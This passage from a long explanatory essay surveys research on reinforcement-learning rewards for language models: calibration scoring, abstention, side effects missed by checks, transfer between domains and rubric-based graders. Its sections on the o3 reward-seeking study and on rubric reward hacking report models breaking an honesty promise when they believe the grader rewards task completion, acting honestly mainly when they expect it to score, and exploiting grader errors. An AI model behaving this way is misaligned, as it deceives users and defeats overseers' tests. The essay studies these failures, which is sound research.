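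Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid this conflict in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model always gives an answer, but it also states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that a model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its chance of being right. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.04 when the model states 20% confidence and −0.45 when it states 90%. When stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right, so the model still gains by finding better answers.

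The researchers found that ordinary training on correctness alone made models' stated confidence less accurate. Adding the Brier term made it more accurate without reducing the number of right answers, and this held on kinds of questions not included in the training. So the choice of reward causes part of the problem. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, but the same answer key can also be used to train a model to judge how much to trust its answers.

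An answer key still can't cover questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should decline or query, such as those with false premises or missing information. Training models to reason made them worse at this by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Such training often includes imitating worked solutions, so the decline can't be attributed entirely to the reward. But a decline would be expected when every practice problem has a solution, because the model is never rewarded for noticing that information is missing.

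By autumn 2026, leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates, out of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

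This spread suggests that developers can correct the habit in a highly capable model. But the rate is an incomplete measure of judgment, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Declining to name a date is also much easier to practise than recognizing, halfway through a repair, that one doesn't know what the database can handle.

### Harm outside the check

Long tasks teach a kind of foresight. If an agent reorganizing a company's records deletes a column at step 10 that it needs at step 200, the attempt fails, and training makes such deletions rarer. An agent that reliably finishes tasks of several hundred steps must be good at predicting what will get in its way.

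Nothing in the reward extends this foresight to people and systems outside the task. Imagine two ways to complete a repair. The bold one passes the tests 75% of the time and damages another team's service 20% of the time. The cautious one passes 70% of the time and does damage 1% of the time. Training on passes alone favors the bold repair. If each case of damage cost k points, the average rewards would be

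bold: 0.75 − 0.20k

cautious: 0.70 − 0.01k

The cautious repair would receive a higher reward if the penalty k exceeded 0.26, or about a quarter of the reward for a pass. But the trainer can only apply the penalty if the check detects the damage.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of how often an action earns a reward in each situation. Engineers might welcome a higher retry limit when the database has capacity to spare and reject it when the database is overloaded. If people gave the rewards, raising the limit would nearly always earn one in the first situation and hardly ever in the second. In a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, raising the limit earns the reward in both, so the agent gains nothing by learning to tell them apart.

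The paper also applies this idea to agents already in use. Customers give the next job to an agent that completed the last one, and a platform may cut off an agent that breaks a rule. This selection can bring in human judgment that the sandbox lacks. But a customer who sees only that the job is finished has little more information than the automated scorer uses.

In the example of the two repairs, training on passes alone would make damage to other services more common, in line with the Price equation. Soubki and colleagues also tested the equation on a simulated trait that correlated with success but was not part of the reward. The equation closely tracked the trait's level over repeated GRPO updates.

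Trainers can make the check cover more side effects by running the whole project's tests, comparing every file before and after the attempt, or measuring the load on a simulated database. Some of the solutions that METR's maintainers rejected for breaking other code might have failed a more thorough set of tests. Penalizing every change the task doesn't strictly require would be simpler, but it would also penalize an agent for correcting outdated instructions or fixing a dangerous bug nearby. Trainers therefore have to decide which side effects matter, and that takes some of the judgment the check was supposed to replace.

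### Attention to the grader

A model trained on thousands of graded tasks may learn to work out what the grader rewards. This is often what the user wants, so a model that aims to satisfy the grader can behave exactly like one that aims to help the user. Their behavior can differ when the grader is wrong or absent. An agent that aims to protect the user's database may ask before raising the retry limit even if asking earns no credit, whereas an agent that aims to satisfy the grader would ask only if it expected some credit.

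*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to separate the two motives. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behavior changed with them.

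They first generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described fictional preferences. For one copy of a model, the documents explained that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. For a second copy they reversed the preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model could not simply imitate an example. After training on them, both copies did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

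gap = log-odds of a style when the grader wants it − log-odds of that style when the other party wants it

The log-odds of a rate R are log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The two parties had to be set against each other because, in earlier trials with only one party, models often assumed everyone else shared that party's taste, so a model could adopt the grader's style to please the user.

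The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. There was little or no such trend in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

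In another test, the model promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
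|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the later version broke the promise in roughly 87% of cases, so the documents about task completion didn't make it less honest than usual. It became honest when it believed honesty would score well, and in that condition it kept its promise more often than the earlier version did. Good behavior in a test is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be responding to what it believes the test rewards.

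The change would have been harder to see in the models' reasoning. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 discussed the grader in almost the same share of transcripts, 30% to 32%. OpenAI reports that by the end of such training, models sometimes reasoned about their situation so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. A model could also recognize a safety test but misjudge what the test rewarded, and conclude that it should follow a dangerous instruction.

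Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the programming settings they tested, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. The researchers doubt that such training would reliably solve the problem, since a model could learn to behave honestly in certain tests that reward honesty without behaving honestly elsewhere. They did find a connection between cheating and reward-seeking. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

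RLVR isn't sufficient by itself to produce this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear, but this doesn't refute the o3 result because the two models differ in both abilities and training.

The variety of the training tasks may be part of the explanation. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. If 100,000 attempts are spread over 10 environments, each gets 10,000, which is plenty for learning its particular tricks. If they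 are spread over 1,000 environments, each gets only 100, but a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 100,000.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model. On each attempt, an AI either reasons about the reward or relies on a skill specific to its environment, and whichever approach gets more reward becomes more common. Practice in one environment also improves performance in similar ones. In simulations, reasoning about the reward could become dominant even if it started out very rare, provided there were enough different environments. This result assumes that reasoning about the reward improves scores on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as the specific skills do.

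The essay's model also treats the two approaches as entirely separate, although guessing what a grader wants is little use to an agent that can't write the code. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort of learning to seek reward, which might not be worthwhile if the agent has to master each environment's skills anyway. Another point in the discussion was that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, even though it has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Varied training could likewise strengthen judgment, such as the habit of finding out what a database can handle before changing the retry limit, provided that enough environments contained a database that could fail.

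## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgment

If training on mathematics and code also taught a model to foresee problems such as an overloaded database, it would hardly matter that there is no check for foresight. Improvement on one kind of task from training on another is called transfer. Several research groups have measured it by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. They found a good deal of transfer, but not everywhere, and they worked mostly with small open models. None of them measured judgment directly, so how far their results apply to it also depends on how closely their benchmarks resemble it.

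### Law, medicine and finance

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. It used 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code and what the researchers call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medical, legal and financial questions. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

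Individual models varied widely around the averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in the domains they had trained on. Two versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner gained 30 and 25 points in their trained domains, and without them the average gain there would disappear. Outside those domains, one of the two lost 23 points and the other gained 24.

Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter version solved 5% of the problems in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter version solved 67%. The larger model probably often gave its answers in a form that the tests didn't accept, since it is unlikely to have been that much worse at programming. Reinforcement learning can fix this problem quickly, and the higher scores then look like transfer on many benchmarks at once.

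The 18 models also differ in size, algorithms and training data, so Hu and colleagues ran their own experiment. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1's solutions and trained three copies of it with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
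|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on knowledge helped somewhat with mathematics. Training on code did not help with mathematics overall. In the comparison of existing models, those trained on code gained an average of 15 points in mathematics, but most of that gain came from one model whose starting version solved only 11% of GSM8K. Neither mathematics nor code helped with the knowledge benchmarks as a group. Scores in law barely changed, and the largest losses were in finance.

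Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over when two domains require similar reasoning. To test this, they had one language model solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and another label each step of the solutions, for example as planning, execution or verification. They compared how often each kind of step occurred in each domain, using a measure that is zero when two domains have the same mix of steps. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge.

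This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of transfer to law, medicine and finance, because the model trained on knowledge problems also got worse in those fields. Its reward on the training problems rose by 71% while its FinBench score fell by more than 10 points. If practice in a domain doesn't raise scores there, we can't conclude much from the failure of mathematics practice to raise them. A score of 26% on MedQA, a multiple-choice test, is also close to guessing, and better reasoning can't supply medical facts that a small model never learned.

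The result also depends on the starting model. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its MedQA score rose from 20% to 54%, and its score for checking statements against tables rose from 55% to 66%. Its score on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 56% to 40%. The changes in medicine and programming were the reverse of the first result, though some of the MedQA gain may again come from answering in the right form. The researchers emphasize that in both runs the trained domain gained about 5 points more than the others. That difference seems more reliable than any claim about which domains benefit.

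### Practice and imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, obtained a more favorable result with a larger model. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One copy learned by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions, and another learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
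|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on all eight of the study's benchmarks outside mathematics, while imitation lowered scores on six of them. Among more than 20 existing models the researchers compared, those trained with reinforcement learning consistently carried more of their mathematical gains over to other tasks than those trained by imitation, whatever their size or architecture.

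Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with those of its starting version and found much smaller differences after reinforcement learning. On mathematical problems, the words whose ranking changed most were logical connectives such as "But" and "So", though imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the task. The smaller change under reinforcement learning makes sense because in GRPO a model learns from its own attempts, which are already in its own style.

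Training that leaves most of a model's behavior alone should also preserve much of the judgment it gained in pretraining. But reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues observed that open reasoning models had lost some basic abilities, including perception. They warn that long training can cause such losses if developers don't take steps to preserve the model's existing abilities.

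The planning benchmark is probably the closest of these to foresight, because an agent has to know what an action will change before it can plan. Its score rose sixfold, but imitation raised it just as much while damaging most other abilities. The base model may simply have had trouble with the question format. The 6-point gain in common sense about time and the 3-point gain in medicine are perhaps more representative. They are real improvements from training on only mathematics, but small compared with the 43-point gain on the AIME.

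Two differences may explain why this study found more transfer than the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-14B-Base is about nine times as large, and it had not yet had the later training that teaches a model to answer questions well, so almost any reinforcement learning might have improved its answers. The smaller model had already had that later training, so it had less to gain. Neither study separates the effect of size from that of earlier training.

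### From mathematics to conversation

Models trained on different subjects usually also get different kinds of reward, so it is hard to tell whether the subject or the reward caused a difference in their results. *Where and What to Reward?* describes an experiment that varied them separately. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts each with the same algorithm. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended chat, and the reward came from a verifier or a reward model. The last column of the table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval prompts on which an AI judge preferred the trained model's reply to a fixed baseline model's, after a correction for length.

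| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Academic subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Academic subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

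Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the open-ended score by 25.6 points, although the reward did not measure conversation. That was 45% of the 56.9-point gain from training directly on chat. On Arena-Hard, the other open-ended benchmark, mathematics training produced 71% of the gain from chat training.

General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model of the same size, had trained on 46 times as many academic questions with a verifier but scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, so more checkable questions of that kind evidently did not help. Changing only the reward didn't help much either, since training on mathematics prompts with a reward model reached only 34.3. The big gains needed both a reward for the whole reply and prompts on which replies could differ in more than the final answer.

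Transfer in the opposite direction, from chat to mathematics, was almost complete. The model trained on chat never saw a reference answer, yet it nearly matched the mathematics-trained model on MATH500. The mathematics-trained model did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, scoring 14.3% against 11.7% on the AIME. An analysis of errors on MATH500 suggests that the models had learned to reason better, because faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while badly formatted answers had been rare from the start.

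The open-ended scores are based only on the reply, not on what would happen to someone who followed it, so they don't show that mathematics training gets a model about halfway to good judgment. A clear, confident answer recommending fifty retries might well score higher than a hesitant one that asks about the database. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Replacing the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered the mathematics-trained model's score from 29.9 to 8.9 and the chat-trained model's from 61.2 to 21.9, though the order stayed the same.

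Some of the first 25 points may also reflect the low starting score. A base model often continues a text when it should answer a question, and a verifier rewards it for answering. The models in this study wrote single replies without a separate thinking stage, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model reasons at length or works as an agent.

In *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, Li, Pang and Yu (2026) tested whether thinking is useful outside mathematics by having one Qwen3 model write the thinking and another write the final answer. On mathematics, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 67.0% after its own thinking and 82.5% after reading the thinking of an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 83.5% when it did both jobs, so better thinking accounted for 94% of the difference between the two models. On AlpacaEval the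 corresponding scores were 46.0, 56.6 and 67.7. Better thinking accounted for 49% of that difference, and the rest came from writing the answer.

This experiment can't fully support the claim in the paper's title. It compares small models with large ones, whereas a test of RLVR would compare the same model before and after training. Half of the difference is also a substantial contribution. The result does suggest that good thinking determines most of a mathematical answer but leaves much of a general answer undecided.

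A second experiment, by Li and colleagues, did compare models before and after training, though it trained them on general questions with a reward model. The researchers combined the thinking of a trained 1.7-billion-parameter model with the answers of the untrained version, and the untrained version's thinking with the trained model's answers. The new thinking alone produced 2% of the gain in reward, and the new answers alone produced 90%. In two other small models, new thinking alone produced between a fifth and a half of the gain on general questions, so 2% is an extreme case. When they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, new thinking alone raised accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the fully trained model.

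The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to raise its score on a general question by writing a more appealing answer without thinking any better, whereas a wrong sum stays wrong however well the model presents it. They therefore tried training only the thinking at first, by ignoring the answer's tokens when updating the model, and found that both the thinking and the answers improved. For the same reason, a trainer who simply rewards advice that sounds wise may improve the model's wording without improving its foresight.

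### Questions about cause and effect

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, come closer to testing whether a model can predict consequences. They gave models three kinds of question, which the retries can illustrate. Suppose one day in five is busy, and engineers raise the retry limit on half of the busy days and 5% of the quiet ones. On a busy day, the chance of an outage is 30% with the higher limit and 10% with the old one. On a quiet day, it is 1% with either limit.

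- An association question asks how likely an outage is on a day when we observe that the limit is high. Such a day has a 71% chance of being busy, so the answer is 0.71 × 30% + 0.29 × 1%, or about 22%.
- An intervention question asks how likely an outage is if we raise the limit ourselves, whatever the day. Only 20% of days are busy, so the answer is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1%, or about 7%.
- A counterfactual question asks about a different course of events. The limit was high yesterday and the service went down. Would it have gone down with the old limit? The outage itself tells us that yesterday was almost certainly busy, so the answer is about 10%. (This assumes, as the study does, that chance events under one limit reveal nothing about chance events under the other.)

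An agent deciding whether to raise the limit needs the second answer, because the first would lead it to blame the retries for outages caused mostly by busy days. Someone investigating yesterday's outage needs the third answer.

Each problem in the study had ten yes-or-no variables, linked at random, and stated every probability. The verifier accepted only answers correct to about two decimal places. The researchers trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 8,000 problems of one kind, and tested every copy on all three kinds.

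| Trained on | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.0% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Association | 87.5% | 57.4% | 14.7% |
| Intervention | 90.4% | 39.7% | 12.5% |
| Counterfactual | 86.3% | 40.9% | 13.6% |

A model trained only on association questions did almost as well on intervention questions as one trained on them directly. All three kinds of question require the model to add up probabilities over the variables that don't appear in the question. Training taught it to do this one or two variables at a time, which is less error-prone than computing one very large sum.

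Counterfactual questions remained hard regardless of what the models were trained on. The standard method is to draw two copies of the situation, one showing what happened and one showing what might have happened, and link them through the chance events they share. In the solutions the researchers read, no model used this method, and a hint explaining it made little difference. The models did much better on counterfactuals with three or four variables and no element of chance. After counterfactual training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 85% of these, up from 67%. The main obstacle therefore seems to have been the complicated calculation, since the model could often answer counterfactual questions when the calculation was simple.

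Before training, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, answered 28% of the harder intervention questions without doing the calculation. After training on such questions, it did so on 96%. Its attempts at the full calculation had nearly always failed, so they received no more reward than guesses did, and training favored guessing. Early attempts at foresight could disappear in the same way. If a model considers the consequences of an action but usually gets them wrong, the reward does not reinforce considering them.

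This is good evidence that RLVR can teach a model to reason about the effects of actions when it is given a complete description of the situation. The study's models did not have to discover that busy days existed, or that they affected both the engineers and the database. Calculating the 7% in the example takes only simple arithmetic once an agent has all the probabilities, but an agent in a real company would first have to recognize that it needs them.

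The study also gives a reason not to draw conclusions about the largest models from small ones. Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed on a model with 3 billion parameters but worked well on one with 7 billion, using the same association and intervention questions. But greater size doesn't guarantee broader transfer. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of existing models, scores outside the trained domain rose 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter Absolute Zero Reasoner, fell 23 for the 7-billion version and rose 24 for the 14-billion version.

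### The bet on many environments

The leading labs train on far more varied tasks than any of these studies did. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes this as their main research bet. The bet is that a model that learns to do millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments should develop general skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite mistakes and ambiguity. It could then learn the rest on the job, as a new employee does in the first six months. Such an agent might read a company's old incident reports and learn that the database fails under heavy load, even if nobody had trained it on databases.

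One argument that gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgment is that varied training favors whatever helps in many environments, including planning, checking one's work and recovering from errors. Some experiments support this. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) presents a large collection of visual reasoning tasks and compares three ways of training on them. On types of task left out of the reinforcement learning, the model trained with verifiers scored 0.377, compared with 0.345 for one trained with an AI judge and 0.328 for one trained on examples. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which training on games and puzzles improved scores on general reasoning benchmarks.

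Evidence from the largest models is suggestive but less controlled. Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits is a case of transfer, but exploits are also easy to check, and the same model judged its own research ideas poorly. The safer responses of o1-preview involve practical and moral judgment more directly. But OpenAI had taught that model its safety rules, so the responses suggest only that reasoning helps a model apply values it has been given, not that practice in mathematics teaches it how to weigh them.

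Some findings count against the bet. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* reports that, in its own experiments with artificial problems, performance after RLVR collapsed on problems unlike those in training. When Hu and colleagues trained their small model on an equal mixture of mathematics, code and knowledge, it gained 1.9 points in code but lost 2.2 in knowledge and 3.6 in mathematics. However, training on three domains is much narrower than training on thousands of environments, and the researchers did not try to find the best mixture.

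Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that models can do worse with very long inputs when developers train them on short inputs and then let people use them with long ones. Patel sees another warning in this remark. He reasons that if skills don't carry over fully from short tasks to long ones, they may not carry over from office tasks to running a business either. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. He regards it as an open empirical question whether skills would carry over, even if laboratories spent a trillion dollars on environments.

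Whether training in varied environments teaches foresight depends largely on what those environments have in common. Variety can reduce the influence of any one environment's quirks, but it can't make up for something they all leave out. If every environment ends as soon as the agent completes its task, a habit that only prevents trouble a month later earns no reward in any of them.

But the same habit might also prevent trouble during the task, and that does earn a reward. An agent that has learned to check what depends on a column before deleting it may also check what depends on a database before sending it more traffic. It could have learned to avoid breaking anything, or only to avoid breaking what it needs to finish the task. Both lessons earn the same reward during training, so the reward can't determine which one the model learns. The later version of o3, which was honest mainly when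 it believed the grader rewarded honesty, shows that a model can learn the narrower kind of lesson.

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total number of attempts, and then giving each copy unfamiliar jobs in which the quickest solution causes damage after the last check. Each copy would have enough information to predict the damage, but no reward for preventing it. If the copies with more varied training avoided the damage more often, or stopped to ask more often, that would support the laboratories' bet that variety improves judgment as well as skill. If they only finished more of the jobs, variety would have improved their skill but not their judgment.

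## Training with rubrics and AI judges where no test exists

No program can check advice on whether to raise a retry limit, and training on mathematics and code only partly improves such advice. Training a model on the advice itself requires another source of reward, usually a grader, which is a person or model that reads and scores each answer. Training with graders has greatly improved models' answers to open-ended questions. But graders score an answer before anyone knows how following it would turn out, and a model can learn to exploit their mistakes.

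### Learned scores and their errors

The most established substitute for a verifier is the reward model, which learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers. It can score any number of answers to any question, so it removes the shortage of practice on open-ended tasks, but it also introduces scoring errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that with a fixed check, training can go wrong only if the model finds wrong answers that pass.

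These errors matter more as training goes on. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's real quality and an error unrelated to quality. By the Price equation, the share of one GRPO step's gain in score that reflects better quality is then roughly

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Early in training, the attempts differ a lot in quality. If the variance of quality is 4 and the variance of the grader's error is 1, 80% of the gain in score reflects better quality. Later, most attempts are about equally good. If the variance of quality has fallen to 0.25 and the variance of error is still 1, only 20% of the gain reflects better quality. Quality can even fall while the score rises, if something the grader overrates replaces something useful.

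In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard" and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to predict those scores, then used the smaller judges to train chat models. Most of the chat models eventually got the highest possible score from the judge used to train them, while the gold-standard model's scores for their answers fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either.

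The smaller judges had seemed reliable. On a fixed set of answers, the largest of them scored 88 for agreement with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect. But those answers were ordinary, and training pushes a model toward the unusual ones that a judge gets wrong.

### A rubric step by step

A rubric replaces one overall score with several smaller questions. Someone, or another model, writes a list of criteria for a particular prompt and gives each a weight. A grader then decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the results. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so an answer earns credit by avoiding them:

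reward = (weights of merits present + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs

Suppose a user asks whether to raise the retry limit from three to fifty before a busy weekend. A short answer advises leaving the limit alone until somebody finds out what the database can handle, because extra retries could overload it. A longer answer covers every precaution but recommends making the change today because the database has capacity to spare. Nobody has given the model any information about the database's capacity.

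| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that extra retries could overload the database | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises finding out what the database can handle | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a safer alternative, such as longer waits between retries | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to undo the change | 2 | No | Yes |
| Claims without evidence that the database has spare capacity | −6 | No | Yes |
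| **Reward** | | **0.75** | **0.70** |

The weights add up to 20. The short answer, which gives the better advice, narrowly wins with 15 points: 5 + 4 for its merits and 6 for avoiding the fault. The long answer earns 14, all for its merits. If the grader overlooks the unsupported claim, the long answer scores 1.00. It also scores 1.00 if the rubric's writer never thought of the last criterion, while the short answer drops to 9/14, or 0.64. Either mistake would train the model to give the worse advice.

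Rubrics can still improve on a single overall score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two by training models on medical and scientific questions with each kind of reward. Their best rubric method scored up to 31% higher than the single score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics, so some of the larger gain may come from practice at satisfying rubrics. The smaller gain is better evidence that the models improved in other ways. With rubrics, the results also depended less on the size of the judge, probably because even a small model can check whether an answer mentions a risk.

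Partial credit also gives GRPO more groups with mixed rewards to learn from. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to rewrite search queries for financial services. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and designed a way to check the rubric against held-back grades. They combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of the search results. The rewards then differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward.

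Grading a hundred examples takes far less of an expert's time than judging every attempt, so this is a promising way to get more use out of scarce expert judgment. Search results improved modestly, by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another. The experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, so a program could check whether a passage contained the answer. This made it an easier test than most questions of judgment would be.

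### How models exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, examines how this kind of training goes wrong. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models that were not used in training served as reference judges. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated how much of the credit the model had earned on newly met criteria was rejected by all three judges.

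| Grader used in training | Rejected credit, medicine | Rejected credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The researchers sorted more than 53,000 of these grading errors into three types. In 36% of them, a criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit for an answer that met only some. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer merely implied. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better grader seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

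The choice of grader also affected results on HealthBench, which was not used in training. With the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, though the grader's own scores did not indicate that training should stop. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score kept improving until training ended.

But even the strong grader couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. After a model was trained with it on medical prompts, the reference judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The HealthBench score rose despite these declines, which is a reason for caution about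 the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* too.

The likely cause is that it's easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded accuracy or avoiding a fault. The trained model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones, similar to the long answer about the retries. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, that they ran each training setup only once, and that their reference judges are also AI models.

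Developers can add a missing criterion once they notice the problem. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages on four kinds of checkable task. The model improved at mathematics, but in one test of Indian-language questions, the share it answered in English rose from 9% to 92% because no reward required the requested language. In a separate experiment, a reward for using the right language restored the habit of answering in it. Answers in the wrong language are easy to notice, but a habit of overlooking what might happen next month could go unnoticed for a long time.

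In one experiment, a model trained against an AI judge lost some of its other abilities. Distillation restored 81% of what it had lost while keeping most of the gains. Developers can therefore repair some of the damage from a grader, at least when they have a version of the model from before the damage and tests that show what is missing.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide, without an outside judge, when to stop training. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' scores peaked. This can help a developer stop before the model starts exploiting the grader's errors, but it doesn't help if the rubric itself rewards the wrong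 thing.

### Judges that reason before scoring

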